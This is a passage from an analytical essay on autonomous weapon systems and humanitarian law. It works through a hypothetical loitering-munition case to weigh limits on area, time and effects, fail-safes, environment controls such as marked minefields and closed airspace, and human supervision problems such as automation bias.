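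A distinction between people and objects as targets is therefore hard to defend on the ethical argument alone. The legal argument strengthens it, because a howitzer's status as a lawful target is much more stable than a soldier's. Practice has so far followed this distinction. In 2019 the ICRC found no AWS in use that directly attacked people without human authorisation. Some countries had developed or acquired "sentry" guns that could select a human target, but these needed a person's approval to fire. The ICRC has since proposed a legal ban on AWS that target people.

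### Area and duration

Planners can limit where and for how long an AWS operates by programming boundaries and a time limit into it, fixing it in one place, steering it by remote control, or switching it on only for a short period. They can use these methods only if the weapon's design allows them.

Wall's first example of a useful limit was geographical. If an AWS can operate only inside an enemy headquarters complex, and the whole complex is a military objective, then using it there is much like firing artillery at the same ground. Wall was speaking for a government that dislikes the term "human control", so her support for the measure suggests that it depends little on that term. Her example works because anything the weapon hits lies inside the objective. The brigade's 50 km² of farmland is not an objective, so its boundary only limits how many wrong targets the munitions can find.

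Existing sensor-fuzed weapons operate within much tighter limits. They release smaller munitions (submunitions) that search the ground beneath them for the heat and shape of a vehicle. Minor and Moyes put the search area of one BONUS artillery shell, which holds two submunitions, at about 32,000 m². The CBU-97, a bomb with 40 submunitions, covers at least about 61,000 m². Both search only briefly, soon after being fired or dropped, and are then spent. The four loitering munitions would search an area more than 1,500 times as large as the BONUS shell's, for half an hour.

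A commander can think of a group of vehicles on a small patch of ground as a single target. Minor and Moyes ask at what point this stops being reasonable as the vehicles spread out. Protocol I gives part of an answer. It forbids attackers to bombard several clearly separated and distinct military objectives in a town, village or similar concentration of civilians as if they were a single objective. The CCW's Amended Protocol II repeats the rule for mines. The rule in Protocol I applies to any weapon, including loitering munitions. It would not apply to 50 km² of fields without such a concentration of civilians, but the reasoning behind it is still useful there. A commander who knows only that there are howitzers somewhere in a large area knows much less about each strike than one who knows that they are behind a particular wood.

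Time adds to the uncertainty because the munitions get more chances to make a mistake about what is already there and because the surroundings change, as when civilians enter the area. Wall said that an attack on a target an official has approved can still be unintended if circumstances have changed so much since the approval that the official would no longer want the attack.

### The howitzer case in numbers

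Suppose each of the four munitions scans each of the six civilian machines once during the 30 minutes, with a 2% chance each time of misidentifying the machine as a howitzer. The chance of no misidentification is 0.98 for a single scan and 0.98²⁴, or about 0.62, for all 4 × 6 = 24 scans. The chance of at least one misidentification is therefore about 38%. In general, with an error rate *p* and *n* scans, the chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

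If nobody intervenes, a munition that misidentifies a civilian machine dives at it. An error rate that sounds small produces a risk of more than one in three that this will happen, because the munitions look so many times.

The calculation makes some strong assumptions. It treats the looks as independent, so correctly identifying a bulldozer on one pass does not change the chance of misidentifying it on the next. It also assumes that no munition has already been used. A munition that finds a real howitzer early destroys itself and takes no more looks, which would lower the risk. Finally, it assumes that all six machines stay in the area and in view of the sensors.

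The first assumption matters most. Some errors are temporary, as when dust or a low sun spoils one image, but others result from how a machine looks. If the software misclassifies a drilling rig with a lowered mast as a howitzer, it may do so on every pass and in all four munitions, since they run the same software. Suppose, at the extreme, that 2% of machines are always misread and the rest never are. The chance that at least one of the six is misread is then 1 − 0.98⁶, or 11%, however long the search lasts, because only the number of machines matters.

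The table shows what different settings would do under each assumption. Halving the area is taken to leave three machines inside it.

| Setting | Independent looks | Same result on every look |
|---|---|---|
| 4 munitions, 50 km², 30 minutes, 2% error rate | 38% | 11% |
| 60 minutes | 62% | 11% |
| Half the area | 22% | 6% |
| 0.5% error rate | 11% | 3% |
| Half the area and 0.5% error rate | 6% | 1% |
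| 2 munitions | 22% | 11% |

The two columns differ most in the effect of time. If looks are independent, doubling the search to an hour raises the risk from 38% to 62%, so a time limit is a strong control. If errors are built into the machine, neither a time limit nor launching fewer munitions reduces this risk, though a time limit still restricts how much the surroundings can change. A smaller area and a lower error rate reduce the risk in both columns.

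The second column is less reassuring than it looks. Both assumptions give the same average number of misreadings in the first row, 24 × 0.02 = 0.48. When errors depend on the machine, they cluster, so a misread drilling rig could attract several munitions in succession. An operator who saw the first munition read the rig correctly could relax about the rest only if errors are of this kind.

The real risk probably lies between the values in the columns, and trials could show roughly where. Testers would need to fly many munitions past the same machine and past many different machines, then check whether the errors cluster. A planner cannot tell from a single average error rate whether to cut the time or the area.

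The settings also differ in who can change them. Engineers have to cut the error rate from 2% to 0.5%, and testers need several hundred realistic looks to confirm the reduction, but the commander can halve the search area that same morning. The effect on risk depends on which half the brigade searches. If the aerial images show five of the six machines in the south and the brigade searches only the north, four looks remain and the risk, assuming independent looks, falls to 8%. The military drawback is that the howitzers may be in the south.

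The table cannot show which row is acceptable, because "reasonable certainty" has no numerical value. It would be hard to call a 38% chance of attacking a civilian machine reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects, but people who take the standard seriously could disagree about whether a 6% chance meets it. None of the figures includes the danger to someone standing beside a real howitzer when a munition correctly attacks it.

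### Effects

Controlling effects means limiting how much harm each strike can do and how many strikes there can be. Designers choose the warhead, and planners choose the number and sometimes the type of munitions. Boulanin and colleagues expect users to know at least the type and number of munitions the weapon can deliver in an attack, because without this information users cannot assess the risk to civilians.

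Limits on a weapon's effects still work when the other controls have failed. Four munitions that destroy themselves on impact can make at most four bad strikes, however poor their software is. A smaller warhead makes each strike less likely to kill people nearby. The maximum number of objects a sensor-fuzed weapon can strike varies widely, from two for one BONUS shell to 40 for one CBU-97.

The weakness is that effects depend on what is next to the target. If each warhead endangers anyone in the open within 30 metres, each strike covers about 2,800 m², and all four together cover about 0.02% of the 50 km² search area. A pilot who attacks a known vehicle can check who lives within 30 metres of it. The brigade does not know where its warheads will strike, so it has to consider the worst places in the search area where a howitzer might plausibly stand, such as a farmyard. Howitzers also carry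 their own ammunition, and if that explodes, the blast may be much larger than the warhead's.

The planners could choose a smaller warhead, but if it fails to disable a howitzer, the brigade may need a second strike. They could also add the farmyards to a no-strike list, but the enemy may notice and take advantage by parking there. Limits on effects are most informative when the area is small or empty enough for the planners to know what surrounds any possible target.

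### Fail-safe mechanisms

Engineers build in a fail-safe mechanism that ends the attack if the weapon malfunctions or leaves its limits, and users set it before launch. This matters more when the enemy can jam the communication link, because users may then have no other way to end the attack.

Mines provide the best-documented standard for limiting how long a weapon stays active. The technical annex to Amended Protocol II of the *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, published by the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD), covers anti-personnel mines that forces deliver from a distance, for example by artillery or aircraft, or lay by hand outside marked areas. Manufacturers must design these mines so that no more than 10% fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up that permanently disables it when an essential component, such as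 a battery, runs out. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still function after 120 days.

For a field of 1,000 mines, the annex therefore allows up to 100 that have not destroyed themselves after a month and one that still works after four months. If exactly 10% fail to self-destruct and the two mechanisms fail independently, the back-up can fail in no more than one of every hundred remaining mines if the limit is to be met. Most of the long-term protection therefore comes from the back-up, which is simpler because it only requires the battery to run down, while self-destruction requires a charge to detonate at the right time.

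These figures are design limits and do not measure how mines have performed in the ground. To demonstrate the limit of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, testers would need to test about 3,000 mines without a failure. The protocol has been in force since December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record, *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*.

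Boulanin and colleagues doubt that it is wise to fix criteria for human control in technical detail, but in the annex states did agree on numbers. Self-destruction is unusually easy to specify, however, because it should happen on schedule whatever is nearby. Testers can lay the mines, wait and count how many self-destruct. The error rate of a target profile depends on the weather and on which machines are nearby, so a single treaty figure for it would mean much less.

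The protocol is also less exact about mines against vehicles. It requires forces that deliver such mines from a distance to fit them, "to the extent feasible", with an effective self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanism and a back-up. The mines should stop functioning when they no longer serve their military purpose, but the protocol sets no failure rate or number of days. If the brigade fired the thirty-day roadside weapon into place by artillery, and the weapon counted as a mine, this looser rule would apply, and the thirty-day limit would depend on how reliably the mechanism worked.

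The protocol does not cover loitering munitions, but its figures can illustrate the risk. If each of the four munitions had a 10% chance of failing to destroy itself at the end of its time limit, the chance that at least one would fail is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. A munition that failed would still come down when its battery ran out, but it could leave a live warhead in a farmer's field. With a failure rate of one in 1,000, the chance of at least one failure falls to 0.4%.

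A fail-safe mechanism can also fail when something it relies on fails. A munition that finds its position by satellite navigation may not detect that it has left its 50 km² area if the enemy feeds it false signals. Designers can reduce this danger by adding a second way of measuring position, or a timer that works regardless of where the munition is. Neither would protect the driver of a bulldozer that the munition mistakes for a target, because a working munition that attacks inside its area and within its 30-minute limit would not trigger the mechanism.

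## Controlling the environment where the weapon is used

A munition that works as designed can still misidentify a bulldozer as a howitzer, but only if there is a bulldozer in its search area. Environment controls deal with who and what is in that area. Users can either send the weapon only to places without civilians, which requires good knowledge of the place, or keep civilians out while the weapon is active, which requires some control over the place.

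### Finding an empty place, or making one

At sea, a planner can choose waters away from shipping lanes and fishing grounds. Large merchant ships broadcast their positions, so traffic records show which waters are usually quiet, although small fishing boats may not appear in them. Airliners file flight plans and mostly keep to known routes, so users can often work out when an area of airspace will be free of them. It is hardest to predict whether an area on land will be empty, because people live there and can move around without reporting it. A stretch of desert may stay empty for days, but farmland that looks deserted in an image taken at dawn may be full of people later that morning.

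Users who cannot find an empty area can try to create one. In the air and at sea, according to Boulanin and colleagues, they declare an exclusion zone for civilian aircraft and ships and then enforce it. On land, they put up physical barriers with warning signs or broadcast voice warnings. Armed forces already use such measures around sea mines, anti-vehicle mines and air-defence systems.

Declaring a zone is much easier than enforcing it. A declaration keeps out only people who receive it, understand it and are able to obey. A civilian trawler that sails into the zone with a broken radio keeps the legal protection it had outside. A patrol boat's crew could turn the trawler back, but an AWS in the zone would only compare it with a target profile. Boulanin and colleagues state that controls on the environment do not release users from their duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

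Users can apply the same measures to keep the weapon from attacking their own troops. The measures do little to protect enemy soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, because those soldiers are already in the area where the weapon is used.

In practice, the brigade in the howitzer case can control the environment only by choosing where and when to search. If the enemy holds the 50 km² of farmland, the brigade cannot put a roadblock there. It could broadcast a warning to the drivers of the six tracked machines, but the howitzer crews would hear it too and might drive away.

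### Four properties of a place

Boulanin and colleagues name four properties of an environment that affect how much control users need and which controls are feasible: predictability, observability, controllability and adversarial character. The table lists what a planner might record for each.

| Property | What to record | The howitzer case |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | The size of the area, the civilians and civilian objects in it, and how it could change during the attack | 50 km²; six tracked machines this morning; working hours, roads, and any fighting nearby that could drive people into the area |
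| Observability | How recent and complete the advance picture is, and what users will be able to see during the attack | Images a few hours old; perhaps video from the munitions, covering only the ground below them |
| Controllability | Which barriers or warnings users could put in place, and whether these would also protect soldiers who surrender or are wounded | No barriers, because the enemy holds the ground; warnings would alert the crews |
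| Adversarial character | What the enemy could do to interfere with the measures or the weapon | Jam the communication link, block warnings, or park howitzers beside farm machinery |

The less users can predict, observe and control a place, the more they must rely on limits built into the weapon and on supervising it. The brigade scores badly on all four, so it will need both the built-in limits and the supervision.

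The brigade can improve some of the entries more easily than others. Flying a reconnaissance drone over the farmland for a few hours would make the area more observable, and the record of traffic would make it more predictable. Controllability depends mostly on who holds the ground, which the brigade cannot change in a morning. Boulanin and colleagues give no scale for the properties and no minimum score, so two planners could fill in the table identically and still disagree about whether to launch.

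The properties also interact. A busy port is hard to predict, but a navy that runs the port can see every ship and stop traffic for ten minutes. An empty mountainside behind enemy lines is quieter, but if a family of refugees appears, the attacker may be unable to see or stop them.

### The record of marked minefields

Mines provide the longest record of attempts to keep civilians away from weapons triggered by their surroundings. Nobody can supervise a mine once it is in the ground, so armies have relied on maps, signs and fences. The CCW's Amended Protocol II requires forces to use "fencing or other means" to keep civilians out of areas containing anti-personnel mines that do not self-destruct. Signs marking these areas must be durable and visible to someone about to enter.

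At an ICRC meeting in January 1994, military experts unanimously said that their own forces used mines responsibly, and they blamed irregular fighters for most of the harm. Brigadier Patrick Blagden, a former British combat engineer, tested that belief in the ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines* (1996), which covers 26 conflicts since 1940. He found few cases of forces using the mines in line with international law, or with military doctrine where it existed. Developed armies did no better than others. Some forces broke the rules deliberately and some by oversight, and in other cases soldiers could not practicably follow them during combat.

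The ICRC had called for a ban two years before the study appeared, so it was not a neutral sponsor, and Blagden had access only to open sources. However, a group of active and retired senior officers, who cannot easily be dismissed as unfamiliar with combat, unanimously endorsed the study's conclusions.

Blagden also found that properly laying, marking, watching and maintaining a minefield was expensive and dangerous for the force that did it. Tollefsen and Evans (2025), in *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare?*, similarly write that safe laying took specialists, accurate maps and reliable fences. In discussing the danger to a force from its own mines, they cite 55 Australian soldiers killed between May 1967 and November 1971. An army short of time and engineers is likely to skimp on fences first, because mines work without them.

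The signs that forces or deminers did put up often failed to last. The GICHD's *A Guide to Marking and Fencing in Mine Action Programmes* (2008) drew on research in ten states and territories and found that people often stole or removed signs and fences soon after they went up, and ignored those that remained when they needed the land. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, one expert expected bushes and grass to have covered the old front lines within ten years of the war. Afghanistan's programme planned long-term marking for 36 km² in 2006–2007 but received no money for it.

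The GICHD holds that marking reduces casualties, especially among returning refugees and other newcomers who do not know where the mines are, and it recommends involving local people in making and maintaining the signs. Croatia treated marking as a priority and had 12,328 signs in place by the end of 2006. But the GICHD also accepts that some people will enter a dangerous area however well it is marked. Signs help newcomers much more than they help a farmer who already knows about the mines but has no other field.

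Boulanin and colleagues judge that warning signs and fences were ineffective at reducing the risk to civilians. States banned anti-personnel mines by treaty in 1997. The GICHD's findings are slightly more favourable, suggesting that marking helped some people but far too few.

How much of the experience with mines applies to other autonomous weapons depends on how long they stay active. Mines from the Second World War were still causing casualties more than fifty years later, and no fence lasts that long without repair. A cordon around munitions that search for 30 minutes would not have to be maintained for decades, so theft and undergrowth would not matter. Blagden's finding that soldiers failed to follow the rules under fire would still apply, because it concerns the first hours of a minefield as much as its later years. Both problems would arise with the thirty-day roadside weapon, and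 anyone who proposed to make it safe with signs would have to explain why signs would work better there than they did around mines.

Civilians account for over 80% of the victims of anti-personnel mines, according to the ICRC's *International Mine Awareness Day* (2025). That figure covers both marked and unmarked ground, so it cannot show how well fences work, but it does show that ground mined to stop soldiers rarely stays free of civilians. Support for the ban has also weakened. In March 2025, Droege and Brehm reported in *Anti-personnel mines* that several states were openly questioning whether to remain in the treaty, and in June the ICRC (2025) warned that states which had once championed disarmament were considering leaving it.

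### Tehran's open airspace

Aircraft are much easier to keep out of an area than farmers are, but someone has to decide to do it. On 8 January 2020, a missile unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 a few minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Because a person fired the missiles, the case is evidence about controlling the environment, not about how autonomous weapons behave.

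According to Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), at about 02:00 Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that US forces used. Expecting the United States to strike back, it put its air defences on high alert and stationed missile units close to Tehran's international airport. It did not close the airspace over the city, because it had assessed a "low" risk of its forces misidentifying an airliner.

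Iran says that it cleared four air routes in the west of the country, stopped traffic between Iranian and Iraqi airspace, and required military approval before each departure. Only the third of these precautions applied to flight 752. The two notices to pilots that Iran later cited came out at 09:19 and 10:23, three to four hours after the crash, and neither covered the area around Tehran.

Because of the remaining precaution, the military knew about the flight. The aviation news outlet FlightGlobal, citing Iran's inquiry, reports that the military sector had received the flight plan and that the civil–military coordination centre was receiving civilian radar data. The missile unit's operator evidently did not have this information. His equipment was probably misaligned by about 105 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from the airport to the south-east would have seemed to approach from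 the south-west, the direction of Iraq. By Iran's account, he fired without the required approval.

Some of this account is less certain than the rest. Canada lost 55 citizens and was seeking reparations, and its analysts used classified material that outsiders cannot check. Fox and Van Themsche (2021), two officials of Canada's Transportation Safety Board, call the misalignment plausible but say that Iran gave no evidence for it (*Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752*). It is more certain that most of the airspace stayed open, since Iran's own report confirms it.

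Judged by the four properties, the sky over Tehran was well suited to environment controls. Iran could see civilian traffic on radar and knew the departures in advance. It could have kept airliners on the ground by issuing an order, which is simpler than fencing off land or persuading farmers to stay away, but it did not. The sky rated worst on adversarial character because Iran expected an attack, which was also a reason to close the airspace. A high rating for controllability means only that someone could exclude civilians from a place.

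Eight flights had left the airport safely between the missile launch and flight 752's departure, and an official deciding whether to close the airspace may have seen them as evidence that the arrangement worked. Fox and Van Themsche suggest that reluctance to close airspace is common. They quote the Dutch Safety Board, which investigated the 2014 loss of Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over Ukraine and warned that states at war "will not implement restrictions for their airspace on their own initiative". Keeping civilians out of an area creates problems for whoever orders it, such as stranded passengers or a halted harvest, so an armed force has an interest in judging the risk to be low.

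An autonomous air-defence system with the same misalignment could have made the same mistake, and it would have had no rule requiring it to ask for permission. Closing the airspace would have protected the passengers in either case, because it does not depend on a person or software correctly recognising an airliner.

### How long a cleared area stays clear

In March 2026 the ICRC warned of a trend towards looser constraints on where forces may use autonomous weapons. Forces that use them in more kinds of places will more often have to rely on a judgement that a place is empty, and such judgements go out of date.

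Suppose the brigade waits to launch until the six tracked machines have left and the farmland is clear. Civilian vehicles still drive in, on average 0.5 an hour. If they arrive independently and at a steady average rate *r*, the chance that at least one enters during a time *t* is 1 − e^(−*rt*). The formula comes from dividing the time into many short slices, each with a tiny chance of an arrival, and multiplying together the chances that nothing arrives in each slice. As the slices get shorter, the product approaches e^(−*rt*), the chance that no vehicle enters.

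| Time the weapon is active | Average number of arrivals | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.08 | 8% |
| 30 minutes | 0.25 | 22% |
| 1 hour | 0.5 | 39% |
| 6 hours | 3 | 95% |

At the same rate, the roadside weapon would encounter about 360 civilian vehicles over thirty days. Its users could not honestly assume the road would stay empty, even if it was empty when they activated the weapon.

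A munition would attack a vehicle that enters the area only if it mistook the vehicle for a howitzer. If each of the four munitions scans the vehicle once, with a 2% chance of a mistake each time, the chance of at least one mistake is about 8%. An average of 0.25 vehicles arrive in 30 minutes, so the risk for the whole search is about 2%. This is probably too high, because a vehicle that arrives late is scanned fewer times and an ordinary car resembles a howitzer less than a bulldozer does. With the six machines still in the fields, the risk was 38%. Waiting for them to leave therefore reduces the risk more than any of the changes to the weapon's settings worked out earlier, the best of which brought it down to 6%. However, the howitzers can go on firing, or drive off, while the brigade waits.

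The weak point is the figure of 0.5 civilian vehicles an hour, which the brigade has to estimate. If vehicles arrive at that rate, a drone watching the farmland for six hours has a 5% chance of seeing none (e^(−3) ≈ 0.05). At the usual 95% confidence level, six hours without a sighting therefore show only that the rate is probably no higher than 0.5, which leaves up to a 22% chance of an arrival in the next 30 minutes. To bring that chance down to 1% with the same confidence, the drone would have to watch for about 150 hours, more than six days, without seeing a vehicle.

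Even a long quiet period is useful only if conditions stay the same. Traffic at 3 a.m. is a poor guide to traffic at 9 a.m., and shelling in the next valley can send a whole village down a road that nobody had used all week. People who flee together also violate the assumption that arrivals are independent. Because they travel as a group, the chance that somebody enters may be lower than the formula suggests, but far more people are at risk if the group does enter.

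The formula also helps with the acknowledged overlap between controlling the weapon's parameters and controlling the environment. In their summary, Boulanin and colleagues list limits on time and area under the weapon's parameters, but in their legal chapter they write that the same limits may help users control the environment.

The chance of an arrival depends only on *r* multiplied by *t*. During a one-hour search, a checkpoint that turns back half the traffic reduces that chance from 39% to 22%. Cutting the search to 30 minutes without a checkpoint has the same effect. For this risk, limiting the weapon's search time and restricting traffic are therefore interchangeable.

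A timer is part of the weapon, so it does not depend on drivers obeying a soldier or on the enemy leaving a checkpoint alone, though it can fail like any other mechanism. But it cannot find or move people who are already there at launch, as a search or an evacuation might.

An area limit falls between the two. Halving the search area removes about half of the machines already in the fields, if they are evenly spread, but less of the traffic, because vehicles come in across the boundary. Reducing a square from 50 km² to 25 km² shortens its perimeter from about 28 km to 20 km, a drop of only 29%. If vehicles are equally likely to cross any stretch of the boundary, the chance of an arrival in 30 minutes falls from 22% to 16%. A planner could reduce it further by drawing the smaller area so that no road enters it.

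The overlap matters when an assessor has to show that an attack combines different types of control. A brigade could enter "30 minutes" under both weapon parameters and environment, and appear to have used two types without having learned or done anything about the farmland. It would be more honest to enter each limit once, under the weapon, and to reserve the environment heading for what users found out about the place and what they did to keep civilians away from it. Waiting for the six machines to leave would then count as an environment control, and so would using a drone to check whether they have left.

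## Supervising the weapon and intervening in time

A brigade under fire may not be able to wait until the farmland is empty, but controls through human–machine interaction can still let someone watch the munitions after launch and call off an attack on a bulldozer. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that IHL seems to require supervision in all but the most static and predictable circumstances, because planning assumptions can fail after activation.

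### In the loop and on the loop

A human in the loop directly controls which target the weapon selects and when it applies force. A human on the loop watches a weapon that selects targets and applies force by itself, and can veto a strike, override the weapon or switch it off.

Boulanin and colleagues list both arrangements under human–machine interaction, but they point out that a weapon with a human in the loop is remote-controlled and therefore not an AWS. Putting a human in the loop means giving up autonomy in targeting. The ICRC described this in 2019 as the most effective answer to the unpredictability of AWS. Machines can still handle other functions, as when a drone flies itself while its crew decides what to attack.

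Boulanin and colleagues distinguish four types of deliberation, which differ in how people and software share the choice of a target. They build on work by Daniele Amoroso and colleagues. The last column of the table follows from Boulanin and colleagues' definitions.

| Type | Who picks the target | In the howitzer case | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People deliberate about the target before every use of force | The operator studies the video and sends a munition at one vehicle | No strike |
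| 2 | The weapon lists targets and people choose from the list | The screen marks five possible howitzers and the operator picks one | No strike |
| 3 | The weapon selects a target and people must approve | The screen marks one vehicle and the operator approves or refuses | No strike |
| 4 | The weapon selects and attacks, and people can veto or cancel | The munition dives unless the operator stops it | Strike |

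Only type 4 is openly an AWS. Types 3 and 4 could use identical sensors, screens and links. If the operator is distracted, overloaded or cut off, the vehicle survives under type 3, but under type 4 the munition hits it. A force can easily move from type 3 to type 4, since the ICRC expects that a software upgrade could be enough to make a remote-controlled weapon autonomous.

Boulanin and colleagues think users are likely to need to supervise an autonomous weapon whenever it is used against people, and perhaps to keep a human in the loop, because a person's legal status can change so quickly.

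### Approval without deliberation

Types 2 and 3 count as remote control only if the person deliberates about the specific target. Boulanin and colleagues warn that if operators just rubber-stamp what the software has calculated, the weapon could be an AWS "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one. For example, an operator who approves every vehicle marked on the screen without assessing any of them has left the selection to the software.

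Boulanin and colleagues do not say how much deliberation is enough. An assessor can check what operators see, since they can form their own view from a clear video of the vehicle and its surroundings but not from a symbol labelled "howitzer". The time they spend on each approval is also informative, though a slow approval may involve as little thought as a quick one. Better evidence would come from trials in which testers mix bulldozers into the alerts and count how many the operators refuse.

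The result matters a great deal in the howitzer case, where the risk without an operator was 38%. If the operator stops a share *c* of the misreadings, the chance of at least one strike on a civilian machine is 1 − (1 − 0.02(1 − *c*))²⁴.

| Share of misreadings the operator stops | Chance of at least one strike on a civilian machine |
|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| 50% | 21% |
| 80% | 9% |
| 95% | 2% |

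An operator who approves everything gives no more protection than having no operator. Halving the search area reduced the risk to 22%, and a good operator reduces it more than halving the area did. But the formula treats the operator's mistakes as independent of the software's. Both rely on the same camera, so both may misidentify a drilling rig seen through dust with its mast lowered.

### What a supervisor needs

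According to the ICRC, effective on-the-loop supervision requires continuous situational awareness, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for intervening. For a weapon at a distance, the mechanism includes a permanent communication link. In a study for UNIDIR, *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Puscas (2022) adds that the interface must be usable and the operators adequately trained.

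Situational awareness means knowing what the weapon is doing and what is around it. The ICRC explains that supervisors also need to know how the system will behave next so they can judge when to step in, and this requires a fairly predictable environment. For example, an operator who knows that the software tends to confuse drilling rigs with howitzers can watch closely as a munition approaches a rig, instead of discovering the error only when the munition begins its dive.

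An operator can intervene at the level of control, by stopping a particular dive, or at the level of planning, by changing the task. For example, the operator might recall all four munitions after a patrol reports that the howitzers have left. A change of task can tolerate a delay of minutes, so a link that is too slow for vetoes may still be useful. Civilian engineers often choose supervisory control for machines in outer space or deep under the sea because the communication delay rules out direct control.

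Stopping the weapon must also be safe. The ICRC notes that an aircraft cannot halt in mid-air and that interrupting an autonomous system immediately can sometimes be more dangerous than waiting. If a munition breaks off its dive too low to recover, its warhead may land on something nobody had considered.

The operator sees a distant weapon only through the interface, which includes the screen, the symbols on it and the controls. Based on research on human–robot interaction, Boulanin and colleagues recommend that designers suit the display to the place where the operator works and to differences in operators' skill. They also recommend that the display help operators understand the wider context and let them concentrate on their main task instead of steering. It could also show the estimated accuracy of its information, perhaps by colour.

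The last recommendation could improve supervision or weaken it. A green label reading "howitzer, 97%" may help an expert see which alerts need a second look, but it may also discourage a tired operator from looking at all. Puscas finds a similar problem with displays meant to explain how an AI system reached its output. They can reduce misplaced trust, but they also make the interaction more complex, which can weaken control.

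Training has to teach operators what the display does not show. John Hawley, a specialist in human–machine interaction at the US Army Research Laboratory whose work Boulanin and colleagues cite, wants operators to know how the weapon works in its intended surroundings and where its limits are. They should learn from experience when they can trust it and when it needs closer scrutiny, and they should practise unusual cases. Hawley describes an operator without proper training as only "a warm body" at the control station. Training must also continue, because skills fade without practice. Puscas adds that operators of systems that keep learning will need new curricula and methods, since what they were taught about the weapon may stop being true as it changes.

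### Twelve seconds

In the howitzer case, suppose the brigade uses type 4. A munition sends an alert when it matches a vehicle to the target profile, and strikes 12 seconds later unless the operator vetoes. The link takes 3 seconds in total to carry the alert to the operator and the veto back. The operator needs 6 seconds to look at the video and decide, which leaves a margin of 3 seconds.

That margin has to cover everything else that takes time, including any hesitation by the operator and the munition's recovery from its dive. Boulanin and colleagues note that the delay between a user's decision and the weapon carrying it out can range from milliseconds to minutes. If the total delay on this link rose from 3 seconds to 6, there would be no margin. With a delay of 20 seconds, the alert and the veto could not both arrive before the strike, however quickly the operator decided.

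If two munitions send alerts at the same moment, the operator needs 12 seconds of judgement but has only 9 after the 3-second link delay. If the operator judges the vehicles one after the other, the veto for the second arrives 3 seconds after the strike. The operator could instead give each vehicle 4.5 seconds, but that is a quarter less than a proper judgement takes, and approval begins to become a formality.

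One operator needs 3 + 6*n* seconds of warning to handle *n* simultaneous alerts, so two alerts require 15 seconds and four require 27. The operator can just manage two alerts if they come at least 3 seconds apart.

Alerts are likely to come close together, because howitzers often operate in groups and four munitions that arrive together will tend to find the group together. The chance that any two alerts come less than 3 seconds apart is therefore probably higher than the roughly 2% expected if four alerts fell at random within the 30 minutes. When this happens, the operator will be overloaded just when several vehicles, and perhaps their surroundings, need attention.

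The ICRC has suggested designing weapons so that they always alert the operator and leave enough time for a person to intervene before an attack. This would be fairly easy for the brigade's munitions. A loitering munition can keep circling, so designers could set the warning at 27 seconds, or hold back a second dive until the operator has dealt with the first. During the delay, however, a howitzer might move away or the operator might lose sight of it. The crew of a ship under missile attack cannot gain time this way, because the enemy controls the timing. Boulanin and colleagues accept that human reaction speed limits supervision there, and they would compensate with stricter controls of the other types. The brigade's time pressure, by contrast, is mostly a design choice, and an assessor should ask who made it and why.

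### Too much trust, too little, and too late

Even when the conditions for supervision are in place, people supervise machines badly. Their attention lapses and varies, and autonomy tends to make them less aware of what is going on. Boulanin and colleagues describe three main risks.

Automation bias, or over-trust, is the tendency to rely too heavily on an autonomous system and assume that its information is correct. The more reliable operators think a system is, the less closely they watch it. The danger is greatest when they have several tasks to do or several machines to watch.

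As a result, improving a weapon does not always make an attack safer. Suppose engineers cut the error rate for each look from 2% to 0.5%, and the operators, who now see far fewer mistakes, stop only 20% of them instead of 80%. Before the improvement, an error got past the operators in 0.4% of looks (20% of 2%). Afterwards, the rate is still 0.4% (80% of 0.5%), so the risk to the civilian machines remains 9%. An assessor who assumed both the better software and the earlier standard of supervision would estimate a risk of about 2%. The figures are invented, and operators might not relax their supervision so much.

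Under-trust is the opposite tendency. Operators who have seen many false alarms, or who work with a confusing interface, may ignore correct information or override the system without good reason. The brigade's operators could then veto dives at real howitzers, which would go on firing.

The third risk is the out-of-the-loop problem, in which the operator cannot regain enough awareness to react properly in time when a critical situation arises. Airlines know the problem well from accidents in which an autopilot suddenly handed control to the pilots. Boulanin and colleagues cite the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 as an example.

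They blame the same problem for two incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq in which the US Patriot air-defence system was involved in attacks on its own side. According to Hawley, one of the commander's first reactions was to ask how to establish vigilance at the right moment, after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The ICRC, citing Hawley's work on Patriot, writes that air-defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate the systems.

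Operators may have understood the situation but had too little time, in which case a longer warning would help, or they may have stopped following it, in which case a few more seconds might be useless. The 6 seconds of judgement in the howitzer case are for an operator who has been following the munitions closely. An operator who has watched empty fields for 25 minutes might need 10 seconds to understand what is on the screen. With the 3 seconds on the link, the total would be 13 seconds, and the veto would come too late.

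The thirty-day roadside weapon would be much harder to supervise. If it misread 2% of the roughly 360 civilian vehicles that passed, it would raise about seven false alerts, or one every 100 hours. An operator working eight-hour shifts would average about twelve shifts between false alerts, and would then have seconds to react.

Boulanin and colleagues also mention the problem of a "moral buffer", in which people shift responsibility for the consequences to the machine. An operator who thinks the software made the decision has less reason to question it. Puscas expects AI and machine learning to worsen both over-trust and under-trust.

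Research suggests that people pay more attention when they have a task, such as searching for a defined object, than when they only monitor. Boulanin and colleagues infer that it may be better to keep people in direct control of targeting wherever they can react fast enough. The inference is reasonable for the brigade. An operator who has to find the howitzers in the video will probably stay more alert than one who waits for the software to find them, though the search will be slower.

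### The Vincennes and the label of under-trust

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and helped direct missiles at them. Boulanin and colleagues cite the case as a famous example of under-trust.

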